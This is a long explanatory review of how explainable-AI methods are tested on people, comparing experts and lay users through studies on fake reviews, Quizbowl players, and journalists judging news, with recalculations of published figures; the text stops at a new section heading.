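# Testing AI explanations on experts and lay users: study methods, results and implications

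## What a human-grounded study of explanations measures

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of AI research that tries to tell people why a model gave a particular output. Most modern models are too large for anyone to work out the reason from their internal calculations, so researchers have built methods that show something easier to understand alongside the output, such as a few highlighted words, a marked patch on an X-ray, a similar past case, or a paragraph of reasons. The field calls all of these explanations. Researchers hope that a person who sees one will use the model better than a person who sees only its answer.

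In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database of scientific literature and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which only 128 (0.7%) included any kind of study with people. They searched titles and abstracts for keywords, so they will have missed some, but even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%. Many of the 128 papers did not report what their participants knew about the subject. Many studies recruited college students to test tools meant for pilots or doctors, and several tested only two or three experts. There is therefore little evidence on whether explanations help trained professionals more than they help other people.

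### One flagged review, four explanations

Suppose a shopping site uses a model to flag fake product reviews, and it flags this one: "Amazing blender, best purchase ever, whole family loves it." The site could highlight "amazing" and "best purchase ever" in yellow. It could give a free-text explanation: "The review is full of praise but mentions no feature of the blender." It could show similar cases, such as two older reviews, known to be fake, that are also full of superlatives. Or it could show a confidence score, such as "87% likely to be fake". Boyd-Graber, Carton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human-Centered Evaluation of Explanations* that designers can present this score as a number or a pie chart. A confidence score shows how sure the model is but not why, so it is an explanation only in a loose sense. Studies include it because it is easy to produce and is an obvious alternative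 to compare with the others.

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) compared two forms of explanation on fake reviews: words highlighted in yellow and a written sentence. The participants, who stood in for online shoppers, were 166 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. A shopper who sees the highlighted words must still work out what is suspicious about them, whereas the written sentence gives a reason, which may be wrong.

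### Three kinds of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) introduced the usual way to classify tests of explanations, by whether people take part and whether the task is real.

In a functionally grounded evaluation, the researcher computes a formal property that a good explanation should have, without involving people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes one example, the erasure test, which deletes the words that the highlight marks as most important and runs the model again. If the model still classifies the blender review as fake without "amazing" and "best purchase ever", the highlight probably marked the wrong words. A computer can repeat this test for every review on the site, but the test doesn't measure whether shoppers get better at spotting fakes.

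In a human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task. The participants are often lay people, who are cheaper and easier to find. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, designed three such tasks around models that sorted product reviews into positive and negative and scientific abstracts into fields. In the first, participants compared the highlights of a well-trained model and a deliberately worse one and picked the more reasonable. In the second, they saw only the highlighted fragments of a text and guessed its class. A confident guess that matched the model's class earned the explanation method a full point and an unsure match earned half a point, while mismatches lost the same amounts. The third task used texts on which the model was unsure and asked for the true class. Two of the nine methods picked words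 or phrases at random, so that an explanation would not get credit merely for being present. Designs like this can rank explanation methods quickly, but people don't have to classify reviews from a few phrases outside a laboratory, so success at these tasks is weak evidence that an explanation would help people in their jobs.

An application-grounded evaluation tests the intended users on their real task. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) had three professional fraud analysts review past transactions from a large online merchant, 500 in each condition. The analysts averaged 79 seconds per transaction with the raw data alone and 51 seconds when they also saw the model's risk score. Adding a list of the six features that had most influenced the score raised the average to between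 58 and 67 seconds, depending on the explanation method. The explanations did not measurably reduce the revenue lost through wrong decisions, and lists of random features did about as well as real ones. In an earlier experiment with the same analysts, researchers had attributed a gain in accuracy to explanations, but they had set the share of fraudulent transactions at half, when the real share was about 15%, and counted every mistake as equally costly.

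This kind of test is useful because it answers the merchant's actual question. But this study had only three analysts, and they met the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may account for some of the differences. A result about one merchant's fraud screen also doesn't carry over to hospitals. Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule is that the claim should match the evaluation, so a paper that makes a claim about doctors should include a test with doctors or something close to it.

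Moving from human-grounded to application-grounded evaluation usually changes both the people and the task. If crowdworkers benefit from highlights on a toy problem and physicians don't benefit from them on real patients, the difference might come from training or from the task. The two categories also don't correspond exactly to lay and expert participants. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, interpret "application-grounded" to include whoever the system is for, expert or not, so a test with real shoppers and real reviews qualifies. In practice, most studies use lay participants. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people rely on AI advice and found that 20 had used lay people or crowdworkers. About half of the 22 papers listed this as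 a limitation.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be good in two senses that researchers long failed to distinguish. Faithfulness is how accurately it describes what drove the model's output. Plausibility, which some papers call alignment, is how well it agrees with what the reader already believes, and hence how convincing it looks. If the fake-review model reacts mainly to the reviewer's account being two days old, but the explanation highlights "amazing", shoppers will find the explanation plausible even though it is unfaithful. If the model had instead learned that fake reviewers rarely use semicolons, a faithful explanation would look absurd to most people.

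Faithfulness is a relation between the explanation and the model, so it is the same for every reader. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) notes that plausibility, by contrast, depends on the reader's knowledge and biases. An expert and a lay user can therefore disagree about how plausible the same highlight is.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a study with people cannot measure faithfulness. People who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility. Better performance with the explanation does not show that it is faithful either. In Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust the highlighted punctuation and make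 better decisions, although every highlight misreports what the model did. An explanation can therefore be useful without being faithful, and a human-grounded study measures usefulness.

Language models have made the gap between plausibility and faithfulness more pressing, because they are trained to produce fluent reasons. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that their explanations of their own answers are plausible by default but not guaranteed to be faithful. Computed tests have not closed the gap. They rely on proxies such as erasure, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that their results vary by task and model.

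### Who counts as an expert

"Expert" can refer to at least three kinds of expertise, and a person can have one without the others. A linguist who studies deceptive writing has expertise in the subject of fake reviews. A moderator who has sorted ten thousand of them is skilled at the task, though she may not be able to explain how she does it. The engineer who trained the classifier knows machine learning but may be no better than anyone else at spotting a fake review. In studies of explanations, "domain expert" normally means a person with training in the subject of the task, who need not know anything about machine learning.

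Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) offer a finer scheme in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, objecting to placing people on a single line from novice to expert. They distinguish formal knowledge (from textbooks), instrumental knowledge (how to apply it) and personal knowledge (from lived experience), and consider each in relation to machine learning, the subject of the data, and the wider setting in which people use the system. A patient with a chronic illness, for example, has little formal knowledge of it but a lot of personal knowledge. Knowledge of machine learning should be assessed separately because someone who knows how models fail may rely on them differently, whatever the subject.

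The results of a human-grounded study depend on the task. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) tested 96 participants with a model that reads handwritten digits and explains its answers with similar examples. Some of the digits were the familiar 0 to 9, and others came from Kannada, a script of southern India. Most adults are experts at reading the digits they grew up with but novices with an unfamiliar script. Participants' response times differed markedly between the two scripts, as did their judgments of whether the model was correct and whether the examples helped.

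Some participants fall between experts and lay users. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high-school graduates because this group knew enough science to follow an explanation but not enough to check the answer themselves.

### What researchers record

The most common outcome is accuracy, the share of cases in which the person's final answer is right. How much an explanation appears to improve accuracy depends on the comparison. Buçinca and colleagues showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. Participants were right 46% of the time on their own, 68% with the answer of a simulated AI, and 74% with an explanation as well. The explanation therefore added 6 percentage points. Comparing only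 "AI with explanation" against "no AI" would have shown a gain of 28 points, most of which came from the AI's answer.

Time matters wherever work is paid by the hour, as with the fraud analysts. Confidence is how sure people say they are of their own decisions, and it can rise for no good reason. The analysts called 24% of their decisions certain with the score alone and 36% with one of the explanation methods, but their decisions were no better.

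Stated trust is what people report about a system in a questionnaire. It is easily confused with reliance, which is whether they adopt the system's answers. In *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Stumpf, Teso and Daly recommend measuring the two separately, since people may rely on a system they distrust when they have no alternative. Questionnaires can also miss the difference between a real explanation and an empty one. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), explanations that users could act on raised task scores, but users might have rated empty ones just as highly if the study had relied on a survey alone.

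Another outcome is how well people can predict the model's output, which researchers call forward simulation. The participant sees the input and the explanation and guesses what the model will answer. This task forces people to study the explanation, which they can ignore in ordinary work. In Buçinca and colleagues' food experiment, participants who had to predict the AI's answer trusted it more when it showed four similar plates than when it listed the ingredients it had recognised. A different group, who had to judge the food, trusted the AI more when it listed the ingredients.

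The last outcome is overreliance, which means following the model's answer when it is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. A simple count of these cases includes people who would have made the same mistake unaided, so many studies ask for a person's own answer before showing the model's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), for instance, counts overreliance only when a person starts out right, sees wrong advice and switches. Asking first makes a study somewhat less realistic, because committing to an answer may itself make people think harder.

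### Why accuracy has to be split

Overall accuracy can hide differences in how well explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes. In the food experiment, the AI was right on 75% of the plates, and participants' overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanations. When the AI was right, participants scored 78% with similar plates and 81% with ingredient lists. When it was wrong, they scored 63% with similar plates and 48% with ingredient lists. Participants preferred the ingredient lists but were much worse at catching the AI's mistakes with them.

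The arithmetic is short. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, that is, the share of cases it gets right. Let *G* be the gain from the explanation on AI-right cases: the person's accuracy with the explanation minus accuracy with the answer alone. Let *L* be the loss on AI-wrong cases, which is the same subtraction the other way round. Weight each by how often it occurs:

net effect = *a* × *G* − (1 − *a*) × *L*

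A negative *L* means that the explanation helped people catch errors. Palod and colleagues' exam experiment provides example values for the symbols. Each participant judged whether each of eight answers was correct. Four were right and four were wrong, so *a* was 0.5. Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw an argument in its favour, arguments for and against it, or the model's reasoning trace, which is the step-by-step text it generated before answering. The values in the AI-wrong column and the columns to its right are calculated by subtraction from the study's published figures.

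| Shown to the participant | Accuracy, AI-right (%) | Accuracy, AI-wrong (%) | *G* | *L* | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9 | 46.7 | – | – | – |
| Argument for | 75.0 | 41.6 | 14.1 | 5.1 | +4.5 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 53.1 | 6.8 | −6.4 | +6.6 |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0 | 44.8 | 15.1 | 1.9 | +6.6 |

With only 25 people per condition, these numbers are rough. The argument in favour made people more willing to say yes, which helped when the answer was correct and hurt when it was wrong. The net effect was positive because the gain was larger than the loss. The last two rows tie at +6.6 but have different values of *G* and *L*. If those values stayed the same and the model were right 90% of the time, the reasoning trace would add about 13 points and the two-sided arguments about 7. If the model were right only 20% of the time, the reasoning trace would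 add 1.5 points and the two-sided arguments 6.5.

Such projections assume that *G* and *L* stay constant when *a* changes. They may not, since people who find a model nearly always right will probably check it less. The formula also weights all mistakes equally. A merchant who loses more from an accepted fraud than from a blocked customer would need to weight each kind of mistake by its cost.

### The expert–lay interaction

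All of this concerns one group of people at a time. To ask whether an explanation helps experts more than lay users, a study needs both groups, each with and without the explanation. The expert–lay interaction is the effect of the explanation on experts minus its effect on lay users. Here are invented accuracies for the fake-review model, with professional moderators as the experts and shoppers as the lay users:

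| | Answer only | Answer and highlight | Effect of highlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators | 70% | 78% | +8 |
| Shoppers | 60% | 62% | +2 |

The interaction is (78 − 70) − (62 − 60) = 6 percentage points. It is a difference between two differences, and the moderators' head start of 10 points plays no part in it. Had the highlight lifted shoppers from 60% to 68%, the interaction would be zero, although the moderators would still be ahead. A negative value would mean that lay users gained more. (How many people and cases it takes to tell 6 points from chance is a matter of study design.)

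These effects can also be split by whether the model is right. Suppose it is right on 80% of reviews. The moderators' +8 could be a gain of 8 points both when the model is right and when it is wrong. The shoppers' +2 could combine a gain of 5 points when it is right with a loss of 10 when it is wrong, since 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2. The interaction, or the difference between the two groups' gains, would then be 3 points where the model is right and 18 where it is wrong. A site that looked only at the shoppers' +2 would switch the highlights on, and its customers would accept more of the model's mistakes than they did without them.

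## Trivia players and crowdworkers answering with a computer partner

In *What can AI do for me?*, an early direct comparison of experts and lay users, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019) gave keen trivia players and crowdworkers the same computer partner. They concluded that the partner's explanations helped both groups, but that the crowdworkers trusted the computer too much. Their data support the first conclusion better than the second.

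### The game and the computer's aids

Quizbowl is a trivia game that thousands of students play. Each question is a paragraph of clues to a single answer, and players hear or read it one word at a time, with the hardest clues first. In *Can AI and People Play Nice?*, Carroll (2026) describes a question about *King Lear* that opens with a minor character and ends by asking for a Shakespeare play about an aging king. A player can press a buzzer at any word and answer. A right answer earns ten points and a wrong one loses five, so buzzing early risks a penalty, but waiting may let an opponent answer first.

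The computer partner was a search engine. Every four words, it compared the text revealed so far with Wikipedia pages and old Quizbowl questions, giving more weight to rare words, and offered the answer attached to the best match. Neural networks were already standard in 2019, but Feng and Boyd-Graber chose this simpler kind of model because it played Quizbowl about as well and each answer could be traced to a matching document. Because the explanations were known to be faithful to how the model chose its answers, the researchers could study usefulness by itself.

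Players could see up to three aids. The first, guesses, listed the computer's top ten answers with a score for each. In one example the Congo River led with 0.1987 and the Zambezi followed with 0.1121. These scores are not probabilities, but a wide gap between the first and second usually means that the top guess is likely to be right. Highlights marked the words in the question that had produced the match. Evidence showed passages from the matching documents, under the name of the top guess. When a player had both highlights and evidence, the software marked the shared words in both the question and the passages.

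### How the experiment separated skill from help

Each aid could be on or off, which made eight combinations, including one with no computer help. For every question, the software drew a combination at random, favouring those the player had seen least. Feng and Boyd-Graber could therefore compare each player's results across combinations, which matters because players' ability varies so much. They used 160 new questions, so nobody could have seen them in practice.

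The researchers recruited 40 experts through an online Quizbowl forum and 40 novices through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that offers small paid tasks. They then dropped people who had answered very few questions, which left 30 experts with 1,983 answers and 30 novices with 600.

Even with random assignment, an aid may happen to land on easier questions or better players. To correct for this, Feng and Boyd-Graber fitted a regression, a formula that predicts the chance of a right answer by adding up a number for each circumstance:

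chance of a right answer = aids shown + player + question + moment of the buzz

The experts' version also included the number of opponents and the accuracy of the best one. A strong player gets a high number and a hard question a low one. If a combination of aids gets a positive number, players did better with it than their skill and the question's difficulty would predict. To see whether two aids work better together, one subtracts their separate effects from their joint effect:

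extra gain = effect(highlights + evidence) − effect(highlights) − effect(evidence)

### What helped whom

Of the single aids, highlights helped experts most and evidence helped novices most. Experts got an extra gain from seeing the two together, but novices did not. Novices who saw guesses and evidence together did worse than the separate effects would suggest, and Feng and Boyd-Graber suspect information overload. They also propose that experts use evidence better because they know when they can afford to look away from the question and can tell whether a passage is relevant. That is consistent with the experts' extra gain but harder to reconcile with the finding that evidence was the novices' best aid. The aids made less difference to experts overall, perhaps because experts were more confident in their own answers.

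The claim that novices trusted the computer too much is based on when they answered. Without aids, novices buzzed much later than experts. With aids, they buzzed at about the same point in the question as experts, but were still right less often. They gave more correct answers early in the question than they had without aids, but their wrong answers also came earlier. Feng and Boyd-Graber infer that novices accepted the computer's suggestions before the clues justified it. Experts with aids also got more answers right early, without becoming noticeably more aggressive.

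One question illustrates how experts used the evidence. It described an essay whose author had refused to pay a poll tax that would support the Mexican–American War. The evidence was a passage about Thoreau's refusal to pay, with "poll tax", "refused" and "Mexican-American War" highlighted in both the question and the passage. The answer was *Civil Disobedience*, and eight of the twelve experts who answered got it right. Three who had the evidence answered correctly before half of the question had appeared, while nobody without it did so before 72% had appeared. An expert who sees Thoreau's name next to the poll tax can confirm the guess from memory, but a novice may have to rely on the matching words alone.

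The other question asked for the author of a book whose preface, titled *Ad Lectorem*, was by Andreas Osiander. The computer correctly guessed Copernicus. Its evidence read "the Ad Lectorem preface to Copernicus's book was not actually by him", which supports the guess, since Osiander wrote the preface. But a hurried reader may notice "not" and "by him" and think the evidence contradicts the guess. Three experts rejected the guess and gave other answers, so experts can also lose points by distrusting the computer when it is right. The paper gives no example of a novice who followed a wrong guess.

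### Can the two groups be compared?

The groups differed in much more than their knowledge of trivia. The averages in this table follow from the study's published totals.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Quizbowl forum | Mechanical Turk |
| Reason to play | Enjoyment, plus prizes for finishing all the questions | Pay, with at least 20 answers and a positive score required |
| Opponents | Other experts, live | None |
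| Average answers per person | 66 | 20 |
| Average answers per combination of aids | 248 | 75 |

Experts had to buzz before their opponents did. Novices played alone, so they could wait for the easy clues without losing points, and buzzing early only saved them time. A novice who answered 20 questions needed only seven right to finish above zero (70 points gained and 65 lost), so a plausible answer on the screen was a good enough reason to buzz and move on. Novices who appeared to trust the computer may sometimes have just been in a hurry.

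The paper does not report a rate of overreliance for either group. Early answering is a better sign of misplaced confidence when researchers also count the wrong answers. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) counted them for language models in live matches against human teams. GPT-4 and GPT-4o interrupted with wrong answers considerably more often than people did. On a question about Van Gogh's self-portraits, GPT-4o buzzed in during the obscure early clues and answered "Rodin statues".

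Some evidence from outside trivia supports the idea that lay people trust a computer too readily. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people from Prolific on decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong and showed only its answer, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the Prolific participants 76%. The gap also appeared with highlights, but not with written reasoning alone.

The evidence that different aids suit different people is weaker. Feng and Boyd-Graber fitted a separate regression for each group, did not estimate how the aids' effects differed between experts and novices, and reported no significance tests for individual aids. The novices' regression had 199 parameters to estimate from 600 answers. With 75 answers per combination and accuracy near 50%, chance could shift the novices' extra gain by roughly 23 percentage points in either direction. The same rough calculation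 gives about 12 points for the experts. Correcting for skill and difficulty removes some of this noise, but the study could still have missed a sizeable extra gain for the novices. Seven enthusiasts supplied more than half of the experts' answers, which weakens those results too.

The regression also controls for when players buzzed, although the aids changed that timing. If highlights lead a novice to buzz after half the clues, the regression does not count the accuracy lost by buzzing early as an effect of the highlights.

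The experiment also can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the answer, because participants in the baseline had no computer help. The evidence panel named the top guess, so it may have helped novices partly by giving them an answer. Evidence can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020) tested whether over 500 people could tell a question-answering system's right answers from its wrong ones. Passages of evidence often misled them into trusting the wrong ones.

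The best-supported conclusions are about changes within each group, because the software assigned the aids at random. Experts benefited from highlights and evidence in a game they cared about, and novices answered sooner with aids than without. It is plausible but unproven that novices trusted the computer too much. The idea that highlights suit experts and evidence suits novices is a hypothesis that a study with better-matched groups could test.

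### Later studies of trivia players

Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022), in *Learning to Explain Selectively*, fixed part of the problem by always showing the computer partner's best guess, so any gain had to come from the explanations. They used the same platform with 20 experts, 20 crowdworkers and a neural model as the partner. A program learned from each player's results which explanations to show for each question. The scoring rewarded speed, with 0.3 points for a right answer halfway through the question and 0.05 for one at the end.

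Experts with these tailored aids scored higher than experts who saw everything, and higher than the computer playing alone. Crowdworkers did far worse than the computer without explanations and roughly matched it with tailored ones, but tailoring helped them only slightly more than showing everything did. The 20 crowdworkers were spread over five conditions, about four in each, so small differences are weak evidence.

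For experts, the program took about 60 questions to settle on favouring question highlights, then evidence, then alternative guesses, the same order as for experts in 2019. Early on it had favoured the list of guesses, possibly because a list is the easiest aid to read. The novices in 2019 stopped at 20 questions, so their different ranking may partly reflect unfamiliarity with the screen.

The 2022 experiment also gives reason to doubt that novices simply trust the computer. In one condition, a coloured signal showed players when to buzz, and anyone who obeyed it and gave the computer's answer would have matched the computer's score. Crowdworkers scored lower, so they must have ignored good advice or acted on it too slowly at least some of the time.

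Experts and crowdworkers still played different games. Feng and Boyd-Graber explain that Quizbowl is too hard for crowdworkers without help, and that playing against experts would make it even harder. A fair comparison of the two groups probably needs a task that lay people can attempt without help.

Since 2019, the computer partners have improved far more than the players. Carroll describes a match that May in which four *Jeopardy!* champions beat a Maryland system from the same research programme by 190 points to 160. In a recent study, the system answered 70% of questions correctly and people about 55%. A player who ignores the computer now therefore gives up more points than in 2019.

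Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied how experienced players handle such partners. In two tournaments in June 2025, 23 players in nine teams worked with AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best. The most informative part was the bonus questions, which a team discusses without racing to the buzzer. The players first agreed on their own answer, then saw answers from two agents, each with a confidence score and a free-text explanation, and made their final choice. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time, a randomly chosen agent's answers 59%, and the teams' final answers 82%.

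Teams that started out right switched to a wrong answer only 1.7% of the time. This overstates how well they resisted wrong advice, because when teams started out right, at least one agent usually agreed with them. In the 62 cases where neither did, they switched to a wrong answer 13% of the time. Agreement could also mislead teams. When one agent repeated a team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, the team kept its answer in 20 of 31 cases.

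When teams revised an answer, they relied on an explanation in about 4% of cases and on agreement between the two agents in 55%. When they chose between two explanations, they tended to pick the one that contained quotation marks or echoed the question's wording, though neither feature is a good sign that the answer is right. Players also favoured explanations that cited specific clues, which were a better sign of a right answer. But Gor and colleagues did not vary the explanations at random, so an agent may have written better explanations for questions it could answer easily.

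The tournaments included no novices, so they cannot show whether lay people would handle the same agents worse. Some strong teams ignored good advice and some weak ones followed bad advice. This fits the 2019 account of experts and novices, but nine teams provide very little data. Practice also helped teams choose between the two agents when they disagreed, with teams picking the right one 27% of the time in the early rounds and 75% by the end. The novices in 2019 answered only 20 questions each, so they had little chance to learn when to trust their computer partner.

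## Journalists and crowdworkers judging whether news is true

News allows a fairer comparison of experts and lay people than Quizbowl does, because anyone can say whether a news story looks true, while crowdworkers cannot play Quizbowl without help. In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) showed 27 journalists and 406 crowdworkers the same stories with the same explanations. They concluded that free-text explanations helped crowdworkers and made no difference to journalists. The numbers behind one of their results do not support the conclusion that highlights help journalists more than crowdworkers, although the result seems to suggest it.

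### A simulated AI with human-written explanations

The researchers simulated the AI by giving each of eight news stories a truthfulness rating between 0 and 100%, which participants saw as the AI's. The stories covered the environment, crime and gender, and came from Snopes and PolitiFact, two American fact-checking sites. Six of the ratings (75%) were right, two of them for stories that were clearly true or clearly fake and four for stories that mixed true and misleading content. The researchers deliberately made the other two wrong, presenting a clearly true story as fake and a clearly fake story as true. Because these two stories were clear-cut, readers had a fair chance of noticing the mistakes.

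Participants rated each story on their own, then saw the AI's rating and rated the story again. Everyone could see the story's source and publication date. The software randomly assigned each person one version of the screen. Some got no explanation. Others saw passages relevant to the story's truth highlighted in yellow and emotionally charged language highlighted in cyan, along with a readability score of easy, medium or hard. (Some earlier research had linked long sentences and scientific vocabulary to reliable outlets.) The rest got a free-text explanation next to the story.

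People produced all of these explanations. The researchers marked the highlights by hand, and the free text came from human-written justifications, like the summaries at the top of Snopes articles. The experiment therefore tests an ideal system. It can show whether good explanations help, but a real model would also produce bad ones. It can't measure faithfulness, because there was no model whose verdicts needed explaining.

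The free text could bring in facts from outside the story, whereas the highlights could only point to words already in it. For example, a highlight can draw attention to an invented quotation, but free text can include the fact that nobody ever said it. Any advantage of free text could therefore come from these extra facts rather than from the format.

### What the accuracy figures show

On their own, crowdworkers judged 73% of stories correctly and journalists 88%. With the AI, crowdworkers reached 82%, which was better than the AI alone. Journalists reached 89%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. These figures pool the three versions, so they include the effect of the AI's rating as well as the explanations. Nobody rated the stories twice without seeing the AI's rating, so some of the crowdworkers' gain may come from taking a second look.

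The journalists had little room to improve. They scored 88%, or about seven stories out of eight, so even a perfect explanation could have helped them judge only one more correctly.

Schmitt and colleagues then compared the two groups' accuracy within each version. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the groups were equally accurate, and researchers conventionally call a gap significant when p is below 0.05. Journalists were significantly more accurate than crowdworkers with highlights (p = 0.02). The gap was not significant when there were no explanations (p = 0.06) or with free text (p = 0.32).

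These tests do not show that the highlights helped journalists more than crowdworkers, because each compares the two groups within a single version. Schmitt and colleagues did not test the expert–lay interaction, meaning whether the gap between the groups was wider with highlights than without explanations. Gaps of the same size can also produce p-values of 0.02 and 0.06, because p depends on the number of participants.

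The published figures suggest that the gap did not widen. The test Schmitt and colleagues used compares every journalist with every crowdworker and counts how often each group has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Dividing the published count by the number of pairs gives the share that the journalists won. The number of journalists who saw each version differs between the text and the appendix, so the table gives the result for both.

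| Version | p-value | Journalists (text) | Pairs won by journalists | Journalists (appendix) | Pairs won by journalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.06 | 8 | 74% | 10 | 79% |
| Highlights | 0.02 | 9 | 67% | 7 | 56% |
| Free text | 0.32 | 10 | 59% | 10 | 61% |

With either set of numbers, the journalists' lead was smaller with highlights than without explanations. The published p-values don't fit either set. With eight and nine journalists, for example, a rough calculation gives p-values of about 0.02 without explanations and 0.08 with highlights, nearly the reverse of what the paper reports. The published values would fit if seven journalists had seen no explanation and ten had seen highlights, perhaps because two numbers in the appendix were swapped. In that case, the journalists would have won about 70% of pairs in both versions, and the p-value would be lower with highlights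 only because more journalists saw them.

The claim that free text helped crowdworkers is better supported. The journalists won only about 60% of pairs with free text, as one would expect if it helped crowdworkers more. But ten journalists are too few to show that the groups were equally good. The paper also reports no test comparing crowdworkers' accuracy with free text to their accuracy without explanations. That would have been the study's strongest comparison, because each version had more than 130 crowdworkers.

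### Trust and the two mislabelled stories

After each story, and again at the end, participants rated the AI on seven-point scales. Both groups found it more useful with highlights or free text than without. Crowdworkers also trusted it more with either kind of explanation. Journalists' trust rose too, but the rise was significant only in the final questionnaire. In the ratings after each story, crowdworkers trusted the AI more than journalists did, both without explanations and with highlights, but the difference was not significant with free text.

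The usefulness and trust ratings are poor evidence of whether the explanations worked. Even among people who saw no explanation, crowdworkers rated the explanations as more useful than journalists did. One of the two trust questions after each story asked whether the AI had classified it correctly, so a journalist who caught a mistake would have reported lower trust for that reason alone. In the final questionnaire, average trust was nearly the same, at 5.1 for crowdworkers and 5.2 for journalists.

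Participants also rated their own media literacy, meaning their skill at finding and checking information. Crowdworkers gave themselves an average of 5.73 out of 7 and journalists 5.67, although the journalists were much better at the task. A study that used self-ratings to identify experts would have missed this difference.

To measure reliance, Schmitt and colleagues calculated how far people moved towards the AI's rating:

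movement = (second rating − first rating) ÷ (AI's rating − first rating)

Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. Someone who first rates a story as 90% true, sees that the AI gives it 10%, and drops to 50% has moved halfway and scores 0.5. (People who agreed with the AI from the start score 1 if they keep their rating and 0 if they change it.)

Both groups moved less towards the AI when it was wrong. Journalists moved much less than crowdworkers on the two mislabelled stories, and Schmitt and colleagues infer that they were less prone to "blind trust", their term for overreliance. This is plausible, but the formula can exaggerate the difference because it makes people who start closer to the truth look more resistant to a wrong rating, even if it shifts them just as much. Suppose the AI rates a true story at 10%, a journalist first rates it at 90% and a crowdworker at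 60%. If both then drop by 25 points, the crowdworker scores 0.5 and the journalist 0.31.

Both journalists and crowdworkers became less accurate on the mislabelled stories after they saw the AI's rating. Schmitt and colleagues add that free text in particular led crowdworkers to trust the AI when it was wrong. They may be right, but their results for the mislabelled stories combine all three versions, so they cannot show which explanation was responsible. The study also had only two mislabelled stories, which is very few for judging overreliance.

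### Lay readers who can open the evidence

Readers of a highlight or a free-text explanation have to trust someone else's judgment of what matters. *Show me the evidence* tested what lay people do when they can also look at the material behind the AI's verdict. The 208 participants, recruited through Prolific, saw eight claims from professional fact-checking sites. A mid-sized language model had judged each claim true or false and given a certainty percentage, and half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two boxes on the same screen to see the evidence the model had used, which consisted of excerpts from online articles, ranging from a sentence to a long paragraph, without the name of the source.

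For each claim, participants had five minutes to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. The researchers had first asked whether the claim was true, but changed the question because people in the pilot study often focused on the evidence and ignored the AI. In the main experiment, about a third of the participants saw a free-text explanation of the verdict, and another third saw a free-text explanation of why the model was more or less certain. The rest saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty.

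Most participants (64%) opened both evidence excerpts for every claim, and only three people opened none. The researchers contrast this with earlier studies in which the evidence was on other websites and only 10–28% of people clicked the links. Free-text explanations made people less likely to open every excerpt. Of those who had one, 55–57% did so, compared with 83% of those who had none.

The explanations made little difference to whose advice people took. The last column of this table, calculated from the published figures, shows how much more often people followed a correct verdict than an incorrect one.

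| Shown with the verdict | Followed when correct (%) | Followed when incorrect (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restated verdict only | 72.8 | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1 | 39.5 | 36.6 |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4 | 32.1 | 39.3 |
| All participants | 73.4 | 35.7 | 37.7 |

Participants could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they still followed wrong verdicts more than a third of the time, even though they could have asked for more research without penalty. The certainty figure may have contributed. The researchers had chosen the claims so that wrong verdicts came with high certainty as often as right ones, which meant participants could not use the figure to spot mistakes. They still followed 63% of high-certainty verdicts, compared with 47% of low-certainty ones.

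It is harder to say whether the evidence protected people from bad advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that includes the published version of the experiment, reports that participants followed the AI in 50% of the decisions for which they said they had used the evidence and in 64% of the others. These figures combine correct and incorrect verdicts. Participants also chose whether to use the evidence, and those who trusted the AI less used the evidence more, so distrust could explain both why they read it and why they disagreed with the AI. Since everyone could open the boxes, there was no comparison group without evidence. No journalists took part, so the experiment cannot show whether experts would have used the excerpts better.

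### A marked phrase and a readable source

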